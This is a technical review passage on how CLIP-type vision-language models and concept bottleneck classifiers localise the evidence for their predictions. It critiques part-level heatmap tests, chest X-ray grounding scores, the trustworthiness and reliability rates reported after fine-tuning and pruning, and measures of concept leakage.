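CLIP could fail on "red beak" because its image encoder didn't capture the beak's colour, or because the patch vectors contain the colour but the comparison with the text doesn't detect it. A tester can distinguish these cases by giving the same patch vectors to another model. If that model finds the part and CLIP's own text comparison doesn't, the patch vectors contained the information.

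Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, did this for part names. They used 2,840 part regions in 567 photographs of people and six kinds of animal. The second reader was LLaVA, a multimodal language model that receives its patch vectors from CLIP ViT-L/14. At each patch, they converted LLaVA's internal vector into a ranking of its whole vocabulary and looked up the correct part name:

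$$r=1-\frac{\log(\text{rank})}{\log|V|}$$

|V| is the size of the vocabulary, and the best patch in a region counts. With 32,000 entries, a score of 0.8 corresponds to rank 8. The main LLaVA models averaged about 0.8 or more.

LLaVA might have identified the part from the rest of the image, so Takishita and colleagues blocked its language model from passing information from elsewhere in the image into the part's patches. The scores fell only slightly. Most of the information needed to identify the part was therefore already in CLIP's patch vectors.

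They then ranked the vocabulary with CLIP's text encoder, using texts of the form "A photo of [word]". To make the class token represent one part, they let it attend in the last layers only to that part's patches. This helped considerably, but CLIP still did far worse than LLaVA, which they think is probably due to the text encoder.

The experiment is good evidence that the information is present, but weaker evidence that the text encoder is at fault. LLaVA reads each patch separately, while CLIP first combines the patches into a single vector, which could lose information about the part before any text is involved. LLaVA also had extra training to connect CLIP's patches to words. Training a small classifier on CLIP's combined vector would help locate the loss. If the classifier could name the part, the loss would have to be in the text comparison. The probe also tested only part names such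 as "ear" and "tail", so it doesn't show that the colour of a beak is equally easy to read.

Some attribute errors seem to come from missing detail in the image. On PACO, Baron and colleagues raised CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy on part attributes from 33.2% to 43.1% by training it on descriptions without class names. Adding features from enlarged sections of the image raised it further, to 49.8%. The second gain suggests that the standard resolution was too low for some parts, although the extra layer that combines the features may also have helped.

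Information about one part of an object may be stored in the patches that cover other parts. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* trained simple classifiers to predict attributes from the features of one part at a time. On CUB, average precision (on a scale from 0 to 1) was only 0.025 higher with CLIP's features from the correct part than with those from the other parts. Preventing the parts from exchanging information inside the encoder raised the difference to 0.062.

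The second figure is also small because the colours of a bird's parts tend to be correlated. The leakage is clearer in faces, because wearing a hat has little to do with smiling. For faces, the difference rose from 0.040 to 0.272. When CLIP's "red beak" heatmap marks the wing, the wing's patches may therefore contain real information about the beak.

### Newer encoders

A 2026 comparison found that DINOv3, an encoder trained only on images, did no better than CLIP on this point. In the metonymy test on CUB, the correct parts led by 0.019 with DINOv3, slightly less than with CLIP.

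Most recent tests of models that match images with text score them against whole objects. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) scored concept maps for one CUB species, the indigo bunting, against segmentation masks. The map for "a blue-gray body" fell on the bird, and the map for an unrelated concept missed it almost entirely. This is a useful basic check, but body colour is the easiest kind of concept to locate.

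Zhu, Faust and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoLIP*, tested SigLIP, which replaces CLIP's training loss with a separate yes-or-no decision for each image-text pair, and FLAIR, which combines patches differently for each text. These are pointing and mass accuracies for the original models and for versions with an added layer:

| Model | Targets | Pointing, original | Pointing, with layer | Mass, original | Mass, with layer |
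|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | VOC objects | 39.7% | 68.4% | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| FLAIR | VOC objects | 27.2% | 80.2% | 47.3% | 74.7% |
| SigLIP | Flickr30K phrases | 29.6% | 50.3% | 27.9% | 45.1% |
| FLAIR | Flickr30K phrases | 27.2% | 52.1% | 35.4% | 48.4% |

The original FLAIR put almost half of its heatmap on the right VOC object, but the heatmap's peak was on the object in only about a quarter of cases. It still scored a randomly chosen matching image-text pair above a mismatched one about 90% of the time.

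The added layer learns 512 visual patterns, finds where each occurs in the image, and builds the match score from their contributions, so the heatmap values add up exactly to the score. Training the layer requires no annotated locations and leaves the original encoder unchanged. But the better heatmaps explain the new score, not the one SigLIP or FLAIR would have produced alone. The layer also takes its patch vectors from the original encoder, so each vector may still contain information from other parts of the image.

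These object scores probably overstate how well the models would do on beaks. Even models that draw masks do much worse on parts than on whole objects. In *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), UniPixel-3B averaged an IoU of 85.5% on whole PASCAL objects and 30.6% on their parts.

### Chest X-rays

Radiologists' annotations provide a similar test in medicine, where the "part" is the region that shows a disease. Luo, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *XBENCH*, compared seven CLIP-type models on 12,601 cases from seven datasets, with 36 findings in all. Five of the models had specialised training on chest X-rays. These are pointing accuracies on the ChestX-ray14 dataset for the original CLIP and three of the specialised models:

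| Finding | CLIP | KAD | DeViDe | CARZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 20.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 99.3% |
| Pneumonia | 1.7% | 60.8% | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| Mass | 4.7% | 52.9% | 54.1% | 65.9% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 4.1% | 17.4% | 18.4% | 42.9% |
| Nodule | 2.5% | 17.7% | 24.1% | 24.1% |

Luo and colleagues grouped the results by type of finding, not by measured size, but comparing masses with nodules roughly compares large spots with small ones. Both are roundish spots in the lung, and radiologists call one a mass if it is wider than 3 centimetres and a nodule if it is smaller. CARZero found 66% of the masses and 24% of the nodules. On another dataset, ChestX-Det10, it found 64% and 23%.

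A larger target is easier to hit by chance. The score for enlarged hearts needs even more caution because the heart is large and nearly always in the same place, so a baseline that always pointed there would also do very well.

The way annotators marked the region also affects the scores. CARZero's pointing accuracy for pneumothorax ranged from 5.6% to 42.9% across five datasets. The two lowest scores came from datasets with pixel-level outlines, and the other three datasets use boxes. A pneumothorax is often a thin strip along the edge of the lung, so a box around it also includes much of the lung.

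Other scores are based on very few cases. All the pointing accuracies for COVID-19 are multiples of 1/32, which suggests a test set of 32 images. CARZero's 53.1% would then be 17 hits, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

Across the seven models, pointing accuracy correlated strongly with the ability to recognise the findings (R² = 0.92). Luo and colleagues conclude that better recognition usually brings better localisation. But seven models is a small sample, and two of them, CLIP and BiomedCLIP, had no specialised X-ray training and were poor at both tasks. Some of the difference in pointing accuracy may also come from how the heatmaps were made, because CARZero, KAD and DeViDe have attention between text and image that can serve as a heatmap, while CLIP has none and requires a similarity map instead.

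Models can also recognise individual findings well but locate them poorly. On the VinDr-CXR dataset, the models recognised pneumothorax, calcification and nodules or masses well, but CARZero's peak fell in the right region in only 33%, 26% and 38% of cases, respectively.

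## Combining evidence scores with prediction accuracy

A model can classify 80% of photographs correctly and have a good heatmap for 80% of them, but these two figures don't show how often it does both for the same photograph. If all the good heatmaps belong to correct predictions, 80% of its predictions are double-correct. If it never gets both the label and the heatmap wrong on the same photograph, only 60% are. To find the actual share, the tester has to sort the photographs by both results into RR, RW, WR and WW (R for right and W for wrong, with the label first and the evidence second).

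Wang and colleagues combined evidence scores with prediction accuracy in a study presented at AAAI in 2025, to find out how further training affects CLIP-type classifiers. They concluded that training makes the models more accurate but leaves more of their correct predictions without valid evidence. How worrying this is depends on which rates one calculates from the four combinations of correct or incorrect predictions and valid or invalid evidence.

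### The fine-tuning study

The study covers CLIP ViT-B/32, CLIP ViT-B/16, and two models from Salesforce, ALBEF and BLIP, trained on 14 million and 129 million image-text pairs. Wang and colleagues used each model in four ways:

- Zero-shot: no further training. The model compares the image with the text "a photo of a" plus each class name.
- Linear probing: the image encoder stays fixed, and only a new classification layer on top of it learns.
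- CLIP-style fine-tuning: the model continues to learn by matching images with class texts, as in CLIP's original training.
- Standard fine-tuning: the image encoder and a new classification layer both learn.

The datasets were ImageNet, CalTech-101 (101 object categories), Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) and CUB. Wang and colleagues drew the heatmaps with Chefer and colleagues' method and called the evidence valid if mass accuracy was at least 0.5. They then defined two rates:

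$$\text{Prediction Trustworthiness}=\frac{RR}{RR+RW},\qquad \text{Inference Reliability}=\frac{RR}{RR+WR}$$

Trustworthiness is the share of correct predictions that have valid evidence. Reliability is the share of cases with valid evidence in which the label is correct. These are the averages over the four models and four datasets:

| Method | Accuracy | Trustworthiness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
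| Zero-shot | 53.74% | 71.26% | 56.65% |
| Linear probing | 72.50% | 64.78% | 75.67% |
| CLIP-style fine-tuning | 80.99% | 67.95% | 81.71% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.63% | 67.01% | 83.52% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn shortcuts because shortcuts are the easiest way to reduce the training error, and that the usual training objectives reward a correct label regardless of the evidence used. Both explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test them.

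Trustworthiness fell in 40 of the 48 comparisons with a zero-shot model and rose in 8. Wang and colleagues call the rises rare exceptions and attribute them to ALBEF and BLIP's limited knowledge of CUB's birds (12.43% and 16.88% zero-shot accuracy), which training added to. This explanation covers only three of the eight rises. The other five were in CLIP models that already classified more than half the images correctly. The largest rise, from 30.57% to 55.43%, came from standard fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-B/32 on CUB. Across all CUB comparisons, trustworthiness rose in six and fell in six, so the main finding doesn't hold for the dataset that comes closest to testing parts.

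Wang and colleagues also tested the models on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs degraded by frost, noise, JPEG compression and other effects at five strengths. The trained models again had higher accuracy and reliability but lower trustworthiness. These results are useful evidence about poor image quality but provide little evidence about shortcuts, because adding frost to a photograph doesn't remove the bird feeder, and the background predicts the label as well as before. Shuffling the backgrounds, as Koh and colleagues did, would be a more relevant test.

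### Rebuilding the four cells

The paper gives rates instead of the cells themselves, but the cells follow from them. If A is accuracy, T trustworthiness and R reliability, then

$$RR=AT,\quad RW=A(1-T),\quad WR=RR\Big(\frac{1}{R}-1\Big),\quad WW=1-A-WR$$

For zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, RR is accuracy times trustworthiness, or 0.6330 × 0.8705 = 0.551. Dividing RR by the reliability of 0.6633 gives 0.831, the share of all images with valid evidence, so WR is 0.831 − 0.551 = 0.280. The table compares this model with the same model after standard fine-tuning. Accuracy, trustworthiness and reliability are published figures, and the rest are calculated from them.

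| | Zero-shot | Standard fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RR: right label, valid evidence | 55.1% | 67.4% |
| RW: right label, invalid evidence | 8.2% | 13.8% |
| WR: wrong label, valid evidence | 28.0% | 13.6% |
| WW: wrong label, invalid evidence | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| Accuracy | 63.30% | 81.19% |
| Valid evidence, all images | 83.1% | 80.9% |
| Trustworthiness | 87.05% | 82.98% |
| Reliability | 66.33% | 83.25% |
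| Accuracy where evidence is invalid | 48.4% | 72.5% |

Trustworthiness fell by about 4 percentage points, but double-correct predictions rose by more than 12. Both RR and RW grew because the model got many more labels right, but trustworthiness fell because RW grew faster in proportion. The fine-tuned model is the better choice for a user who wants as many well-founded labels as possible, although a correct label from the zero-shot model is slightly more likely to have valid evidence.

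By the same calculation, double-correct predictions increased after training in 42 of the 48 comparisons. Five of the six decreases were on CalTech-101, where the zero-shot models were already accurate and had less to gain. Standard fine-tuning raised ALBEF's accuracy there from 77.02% to 95.91% but lowered its double-correct share from 58.8% to 47.0%. This is a much stronger warning than the ImageNet result, because the model made fewer well-founded predictions in total after fine-tuning.

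Trustworthiness can also fall without any heatmap getting worse. Let V be the share of all images with valid evidence. From the definitions,

$$\frac{T}{V}=\frac{R}{A}$$

If valid evidence were equally common among correct and incorrect predictions, T would equal V and R would equal A. T also approaches V as accuracy approaches 100%, since nearly every prediction is then correct. In the ImageNet example, trustworthiness fell by 4 points, while V fell by only 2.1. The rest of the fall in trustworthiness came from a weaker link between valid evidence and correct predictions, possibly because the fine-tuned model recognised more of the difficult photographs, such as those with small or partly hidden objects, for which heatmaps tend to fail anyway.

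CUB is an even clearer case. After standard fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-B/16, the trustworthiness score fell from 29.38% to 27.98%, even though the heatmaps passed more often (V rose from 23.7% to 27.3%).

Reliability adds little information beyond accuracy. In the ImageNet example, it was 3.0 points above accuracy before fine-tuning and 2.1 points above it afterwards. Wang and colleagues take the rise in reliability as a sign that valid evidence helps fine-tuned models predict correctly. But accuracy rose even more on images with invalid evidence, from 48.4% to 72.5%. Accuracy was about 18 points higher with valid evidence than with invalid evidence before fine-tuning, and about 11 points higher afterwards, so the link between valid evidence and correct predictions seems to have weakened.

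A related problem is that the double-correct share can rise through better classification alone. Choe and colleagues pointed this out in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* for "localization accuracy", a measure long used in their field that counts the images where both the class and the box are right. They instead scored the heatmap for the true class on every image, whatever the model predicted. V serves the same purpose here.

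### Boxes, classes and thresholds

The type of annotation may matter more to trustworthiness than the training method. These are averages over the four models, calculated from the paper's results:

| Dataset | Target | Zero-shot | Linear probing | CLIP-style | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Dogs | Box | 94.1% | 92.0% | 88.0% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet | Box | 89.0% | 81.9% | 84.1% | 85.3% |
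| CalTech-101 | Outline | 68.6% | 59.1% | 64.4% | 56.5% |
| CUB | Outline | 33.3% | 26.2% | 35.2% | 33.6% |

Scores are far higher on the two datasets with boxes than on the two with outlines, and boxes are easy to match. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the object fills 35.8% of the image in an average category, so a uniform heatmap would often get more than halfway to the 0.5 threshold. In Choe and colleagues' tests, a blob at the image's centre matched the ImageNet box 52.5% of the time.

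The datasets also differ in their photographs and categories, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the boxes. CUB has both boxes and outlines, so scoring the same CUB heatmaps against each would show this without new training.

The targets are also whole objects, so neither rate measures part localisation. A tester can use the same rates for parts by replacing the object outline with a part mask. Mass accuracy has a low maximum for small parts, so the threshold should then apply to the rescaled score instead.

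Wang and colleagues drew each heatmap for the annotated class. This choice affects reliability but not trustworthiness, which covers only correct predictions. For the 28.0% of ImageNet images in the zero-shot model's WR cell, the valid heatmap is for a class the model did not predict. Calling these cases a failure to use valid evidence assumes that the model based its wrong prediction on the same evidence.

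With a threshold of 0.5, a heatmap with a mass accuracy of 0.51 counts as valid and one with 0.49 as invalid, although the two would look almost the same. If training lowered every score by 0.02, the effect on trustworthiness would depend on how many correct predictions had scores between 0.50 and 0.52. Reporting the cells at several thresholds would show how much the results depend on this choice.

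Another option is to split each image between cells. *Multi-Rationale Explainable Object Recognition via Contrastive Conditional Inference* (2025) does this for written reasons. If the model gets the label and three of four annotated reasons right, the image adds 0.75 to RR and 0.25 to RW. For heatmaps, mass accuracy could replace the share of correct reasons. A small change in score would then no longer move a whole image from one cell to another, but a heatmap spread evenly over the image would earn partial credit, which makes a baseline more important.

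*VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two results into one score per question. Each of its 1,157 questions asks the model for an answer and a mask of the supporting evidence. The score is the geometric mean of an answer score and a mask score, both slightly smoothed. Without the smoothing, a right answer would get 0.70 with a mask score of 0.49 and only slightly more, 0.71, with a mask score of 0.51. A perfect mask can't make up for a wrong answer. However, a low score doesn't show whether the answer or the mask was at fault, whereas the four cells do.

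### The robustness checks

Wang and colleagues tested several of their other choices, using CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet. The zero-shot model scored 89.39% on trustworthiness. The trained versions scored 84.23% to 86.46% with a different optimiser, and 84.72% to 86.59% with different learning rates. A different heatmap method lowered all the scores, but the zero-shot model still scored highest. The fall in trustworthiness on ImageNet therefore doesn't depend on one training setup. But none of these checks varied the threshold or replaced the boxes with outlines.

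The results also come from single runs. Wang and colleagues report that repeating a run with the same setup gave the same results, but this doesn't show how much the rates would vary if the training images came in a different order.

Two further training methods provide their best support. CoOp learns vectors that replace the words around the class name, and Tip-Adapter adds a trainable store of examples. The averages are over both CLIP models and all four datasets, and the double-correct shares are again a calculation from the published rates:

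| Method | Accuracy | Trustworthiness | Reliability | Double-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 64.15% | 70.05% | 67.65% | 45.3% |
| CoOp | 75.80% | 54.43% | 78.84% | 41.2% |
| Tip-Adapter | 76.73% | 52.24% | 81.00% | 39.7% |

Here double-correct predictions became rarer as well, so the choice of rate can't explain the decline.

But the CoOp result also casts doubt on the explanation. CoOp leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, so the image encoder produces the same vector for each photograph as before and can't have learned to use backgrounds. Yet the trustworthiness of ViT-B/16 on CUB fell from 29.38% to 2.35%. The new text vectors may match background information that was already in the image vector, or the heatmap method may work badly with them. Repeating the test with the patch decomposition would help separate these possibilities.

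Wang and colleagues don't measure faithfulness, arguing that faithfulness tests mainly evaluate heatmap methods and that an earlier comparison found Chefer and colleagues' method to be the best. But a good ranking on other models doesn't guarantee that the method works equally well before and after fine-tuning, as Wang and colleagues' comparison requires.

### First-person video

In 2026, Wang and different coauthors applied the two rates to videos filmed from the camera wearer's viewpoint. They wanted to know how a model is affected by pruning, which removes some of its weights so that it runs faster on a robot. The main model was ActionCLIP, a version of CLIP that recognises actions in video.

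The evidence for an action is the object that the person handles, such as the wrench in "pass the wrench". The researchers scored it in two ways. The temporal test checks whether the model can tell which frames contain the object, and the spatial test checks whether a heatmap marks the object in those frames. These are the spatial results on Ego-Exo4D, a dataset of skilled activities, after removing 20% of the vision encoder's weights:

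| Version | Accuracy | Trustworthiness | Reliability | Double-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 58.83% | 16.48% | 60.45% | 10.04% |
| One-shot magnitude pruning | 3.25% | 86.36% | 5.82% | 1.14% |
| ECoFLaP | 38.76% | 19.23% | 47.91% | 9.50% |
| The researchers' own method | 49.88% | 17.20% | 51.27% | 9.68% |

The model with the highest trustworthiness gets almost every action wrong after magnitude pruning, but most of its few correct predictions have valid evidence. A larger version of ActionCLIP, pruned by 25%, reached 100% trustworthiness on a dataset of kitchen videos, but its double-correct share was only 0.07%, which probably means a single clip.

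Wang and colleagues conclude that pruned models still find the right object but make worse use of it. On the kitchen videos, ECoFLaP at 20% lowered spatial reliability by 11.09 points and object-naming accuracy by 11.02 points, so the fall in reliability may almost entirely reflect the fall in accuracy.

The paper's own pruning method uses the model's heatmaps to decide which weights to keep. On the kitchen videos, this raised verb accuracy from 32.9% to 35.9% and the temporal double-correct share from 28.6% to 32.7%. The spatial double-correct share barely changed, at 9.7% with the heatmaps and 9.8% without them. The method makes pruned models more accurate, but this comparison doesn't show that they base their predictions on the right parts of the image more often.

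The spatial scores are not comparable with those of the earlier study, because the validity test changed to

$$F=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2P+C},\qquad \beta=10$$

where P is mass accuracy and C is the heatmap's average value on the object. Setting β to 10 gives C far more weight than P. The researchers reason that a robot's operator can ignore some spillover onto the background but may miss the object entirely if the heatmap doesn't mark it. That makes sense for a display. As a test of evidence it is very lenient: a heatmap with the value 1 everywhere has C = 1, and if the object fills 1% of the frame, F is 0.505 and the heatmap passes.

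C also depends on how large the heatmap's values are. On Ego-Exo4D, the unpruned CLIP models ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 had similar accuracy (62.44% and 64.06%), but their spatial trustworthiness was 14.11% and 0.55%. ViT-B/16's smaller patches may have changed the scale of the heatmaps more than the evidence behind the predictions.

### Which figures to publish

A paper should publish all four cells as shares of all test images, along with the number of images, so that readers can calculate every rate and see when one is based on only a few predictions. It should report accuracy and V alongside trustworthiness and reliability, which are hard to interpret without them. For part tests, it should also provide the cells for each part.

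Each evidence score needs a baseline at the same threshold, such as the share of images in which a uniform heatmap would pass that threshold. When a prediction is wrong, evaluators should show the heatmaps for both the predicted class and the annotated class.

Comparing two models' trustworthiness is fairer on the images that both classify correctly, because otherwise the more accurate model is also scored on extra, harder images. Wang and colleagues chose their example heatmaps from images that all four methods classified correctly, and the trained models do seem to highlight more background in them. Measuring trustworthiness over all such images would have given better evidence than a few examples.

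*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) shows why it helps to check the prediction and the evidence together for each case, although it judges written reasons instead of heatmaps. Training four models on examples of reasoning raised the average share of cases with both a correct prediction and a valid reason from 32.9% to 58.9%, and reduced the share with neither from 21.8% to 5.9%. In the remaining 35.2% of cases, down from 45.3%, only the prediction or only the reason was right, so even after training, either score alone was a poor guide to the other.

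## Testing classifiers that predict through named attributes

A concept bottleneck model predicts the label only from its concept scores, so a concept that uses the wrong part of the image can affect every prediction that depends on it. Training often does little to prevent this. Suppose half the birds in a dataset have white throats, and wing colour predicts throat colour correctly for 95% of them. The usual training loss for one concept is

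$$L=-\big[y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

where y is 1 if the throat is white and 0 if not, and p is the model's score. A model that always answers 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. One that uses only the wing, and answers 0.95 or 0.05, gets down to about 0.20. The loss has no term for position, and the throat adds information only for the one bird in twenty that breaks the pattern.

### A separate attention map for each part

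Ramachandram designed PF-CBM, a concept bottleneck model for CUB, to stop a throat concept from using the wing. It works in five steps:

1. DINOv3, with its weights fixed, turns the photograph into 1,024 patch vectors.
2. A small network called the gate gives each patch a value between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to show the bird.
3. Twelve trainable vectors, the part queries, each produce an attention map and use it to take a weighted average of the patches.
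4. The fixed table of attributes and parts limits "white throat" to the average from the throat query. The attributes for size and shape use a separate query for the whole bird.
5. A linear classifier predicts the species from the 312 attribute scores.

Leaving out a term that is the same for every patch, the attention of query p to patch n depends on

$$S_{p,n}=\frac{q_p\cdot k_n}{\sqrt d}+\ln(g_n+\varepsilon)-\frac{\lVert x_n-\mu_p\rVert^2}{2\sigma_p^2}$$

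where $q_p$ is the query, $k_n$ the patch's key, $g_n$ its gate value and $x_n$ its position. The tiny constant ε prevents a logarithm of zero. The last term is the spatial prior, which favours patches near $\mu_p$, the part's usual position. The width $\sigma_p$ starts at 5 patches, so a patch 10 patches from the usual position keeps e⁻², or about 14%, of the weight it would otherwise have. On a grid 32 patches wide, a good match between query and patch can easily outweigh that.

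Ramachandram also added a keypoint loss, which penalises the distance between the centroid of each attention map and the annotated keypoint. Changing the number of photographs that contribute to this loss had very different effects on accuracy and localisation:

| Photographs in the keypoint loss | Accuracy | Pointing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 8.0% |
| About 27 | 88.5% | 52.8% |
| All 5,394 | 88.9% | 70.4% |

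Using all the photographs instead of 27 raised pointing accuracy by 17.6 percentage points but classification accuracy by only 0.4, or about 23 of CUB's 5,794 test photographs. The first 27 made more difference to classification accuracy, so localisation may help somewhat. But you can't tell from a classification accuracy of 86.4% that the attention maps were nearly always in the wrong place.

The first row also shows that the fixed table guarantees only which query an attribute uses, not where that query attends. Ramachandram calls the localisation structural because a wing attribute cannot use the beak query's average, whatever happens in training. This is correct, but the beak query can still attend to the wing. The model with 8.0% pointing accuracy has the same table.

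The concept loss should be lower when the throat query covers the throat, because the table gives that query only throat attributes to predict, and these should be easier to predict from the throat. Ramachandram says the queries need the prior because the loss is the same whichever query covers which part, which isn't quite right. However, the low score suggests that the difference is very small in CUB, as one would expect if the parts' attributes are strongly correlated.

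An earlier version of the paper credited the prior with much more, reporting 69.5% pointing accuracy for a model that supposedly needed no keypoints on individual photographs. The later result with the keypoint loss switched off suggests that most of that accuracy came from the keypoints. In one photograph from that later run, the beak and eye maps were already close to their targets, but the wing map spread over most of the body and the tail map shifted towards the head. With 27 photographs in the loss, all six of the maps shown moved to the right parts.

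These results come from a single dataset, in which most photographs show one bird in a fairly standard pose. Ramachandram expects scenes with several objects or unusual viewpoints to need further changes to the model. The loss and the test also both measure closeness to the same keypoints, so a fairer test would use masks, or parts left out of the keypoint loss. Because all 27 beak attributes share one attention map, the test can't distinguish the evidence for a beak's colour from the evidence for its shape. Even when a map falls on the throat, the evidence may come from the wing, because DINOv3 mixes information between patches.

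Attributes can be wrong even when the attention map is right. In a photograph of a Tennessee warbler, the model attended to the back, nape and beak but gave a wrong attribute for each, with a score of at least 0.97. For a lazuli bunting, the six highest-scoring attributes were all "blue", and all six contradicted CUB's labels. Ramachandram blames the bunting's mismatches on the labels or the choice of colour names, which is plausible because the plumage in the photograph is blue. The model identified both species correctly. The warbler would therefore count as double-correct in the four-cell scheme, although some of the stated reasons were false. A test of a concept bottleneck model should also check whether each attribute is correct.

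### Label information in the concept scores

A concept score is a number between 0 and 1, so it can contain more information than a yes or no. Suppose a model scores "red beak" at 0.91 for zebra finches and 0.97 for cardinals. A user would read both as "yes", but the classifier can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage, because information about the label reaches the classifier through a score that is supposed to describe only the beak.

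Ramachandram compared two ways of training PF-CBM. In joint training, errors in the species label also adjust the attribute scores. In sequential training, the attribute scores learn only from the attribute labels, and the classifier then learns from the finished scores. Mutual information measures how much one concept score C reveals about the species Y:

$$I(C;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid C)$$

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the species before one knows the score, and H(Y|C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The results, with mutual information averaged over the concepts, were:

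| | Joint | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 77.1% |
| Pointing accuracy | 70.8% | 64.2% |
| Mutual information | 0.660 | 0.321 |

Ramachandram uses the difference in accuracy to measure how much label information joint training adds to the scores. Some of this information could be legitimate, such as a precise shade of red that CUB's label "red" doesn't record. But leakage is the more likely explanation for most of it. In earlier runs with similar accuracies (87.7% with joint training and 76.0% without), joint training made the model much better at naming species but no better at recognising attributes. The jointly trained model was slightly worse at ranking birds that have an attribute above birds that don't, and its attribute scores were much worse as probabilities, with an average calibration error of 0.233 against 0.020.

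In the same runs, randomly corrupting half the concepts lowered the sequential model's accuracy to 1.4% but the joint model's only to 68.2%. Ramachandram argues that a genuine bottleneck should lose most of its accuracy under this corruption, as the sequential model did, and that the joint model kept more because its scores contained extra label information. The results may overstate the difference between the models, because most CUB attributes are absent from any one bird, so well-calibrated scores are mostly small and random values could overwhelm them.

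A part-localisation test can't detect leakage, because leaked information can come from the right part of the image. The joint model here would score better on such a test, since it has the higher pointing accuracy. A tester who wants to know whether the scores measure the attributes they are named after should also report calibration and mutual information.

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) try to reduce leakage directly with f-CBM, a model that adds a leakage penalty to the training loss and replaces the linear classifier with a more flexible one. They report that it had the best trade-off between accuracy, concept detection and leakage in their experiments. A lower leakage score still wouldn't show that the model predicted "white throat" from the throat, because it could predict throat colour from the wing without encoding any extra information about the species.

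### Other datasets and concept lists

High accuracy also hides poor localisation on other datasets. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SL-CBM*, tested concept bottleneck models on RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with masks for 18 attributes such as horns:

| Model | Accuracy | Concept IoU | Share of selected region on the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM, ResNet-50 | 89.05% | 6.16% | 21.61% |
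| PCBM, ViT-B/16 | 90.18% | 4.65% | 13.87% |
| CCS | 98.68% | 17.13% | 39.32% |
| SL-CBM | 99.11% | 16.21% | 44.57% |

Zhang and colleagues developed SL-CBM to improve localisation. It computes a map for each concept as part of its prediction, while the other models' maps come from Grad-CAM, so some of the difference between models may come from the heatmap method. SL-CBM also combines its maps with the similarity between each concept and the whole image, so a concept's score can depend on something its map doesn't show.

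The choice of concept texts can matter more for localisation than for accuracy. DOT-CBM, from Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Fine-Grained Visual-Concept Relations by Disentangled Optimal Transport Concept Bottleneck Models*, divides the patches among the concepts by optimal transport, a method for moving goods from suppliers to customers at the lowest cost. In its basic form, the problem is

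$$\min_{T\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}C_{ij},\qquad \sum_j T_{ij}=a_i,\quad \sum_i T_{ij}=b_j$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the amount that patch i sends to concept j, and $C_{ij}$ is lower for a better match. Each patch has a limited amount $a_i$ to send, which DOT-CBM takes from the class token's attention, and each concept receives a fixed amount $b_j$. If a wing patch sends most of its amount to "black wing", it has little left for "red beak". The amounts that a concept receives from the patches form its heatmap.

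Xie and colleagues turned each heatmap into a box and compared it with a box around the part. Their main score, mean average precision (mAP), counts a box as correct if the IoU is at least 0.5. They trained DOT-CBM on CUB with three sets of concepts:

| Concepts | Accuracy | mAP for parts |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 80.94% | 48.21% |
| From a language model, separate for each species | 84.73% | 40.32% |
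| From a language model, shared between species | 85.39% | 53.47% |

The two generated sets differ by less than 1 percentage point in accuracy but by 13 in localisation. Xie and colleagues attribute this to how often concepts occur together. If "white throat" and "black wing" belong only to one species, they always appear together in training, so separating them does little to improve the model's accuracy. When other species share one concept but not the other, confusing them lowers accuracy. By contrast, switching DOT-CBM's image encoder between CLIP, MAE and DINOv2 changed the part score on CUB by only about 1 point.

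Readers need to know the cut-off used to draw the boxes before they can compare the box scores with another paper's. The paper's supplement describes each box as the smallest rectangle around the top 60% of the heatmap's values. If this means 60% of the patches, the rectangle covers at least 60% of the image, and its IoU can reach 0.5 only for a part whose own box fills at least 30% of the image. Hardly any beaks are that large, so an mAP of 53.47% suggests that the actual cut-off was different.

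### Concept scores from CLIP

Many concept bottleneck models get their scores from CLIP, which avoids labelling attributes but can add concepts that aren't visible. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) call this concept hallucination in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*. On CUB, CLIP's average score for a concept was 15.58 in photographs where it was visible, 15.61 in photographs of the same species where it wasn't, and 12.73 in photographs of another species without it. The average therefore depended much more on the species than on whether the concept was visible. In half the comparisons within a species, the photographs without the concept scored higher.

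Close-ups may explain part of this result. Kazmierczak and colleagues note that photographs with a missing concept are more often close-ups, and that close-ups tend to raise CLIP's scores. A better test would be to crop out or cover the part in the same photograph.

Their remedy, CHILI, builds on the patch decomposition of Gandelsman and colleagues, which gives a heatmap for each attention head in each layer. A filter first removes isolated extreme values. CHILI then weights every head by how well its heatmaps match concept masks in a set of training images:

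$$w_{l,h}=\mathbb{E}\big[1-e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{IoU}}\big]$$

A head that never overlaps with the masks gets a weight of 0, and α controls how fast the weight rises with the overlap. The weighted heatmaps add up to an "object" score, and what remains after weighting becomes the "context" score.

CHILI improved the results only slightly. It raised the AUC from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB and from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet. An AUC of 0.5 means that, given two photographs from the same class, one with the concept and one without, the score ranks them correctly half the time, as guessing would. On ImageNet's part masks, the mean IoU rose from 46.17% to 47.74%.

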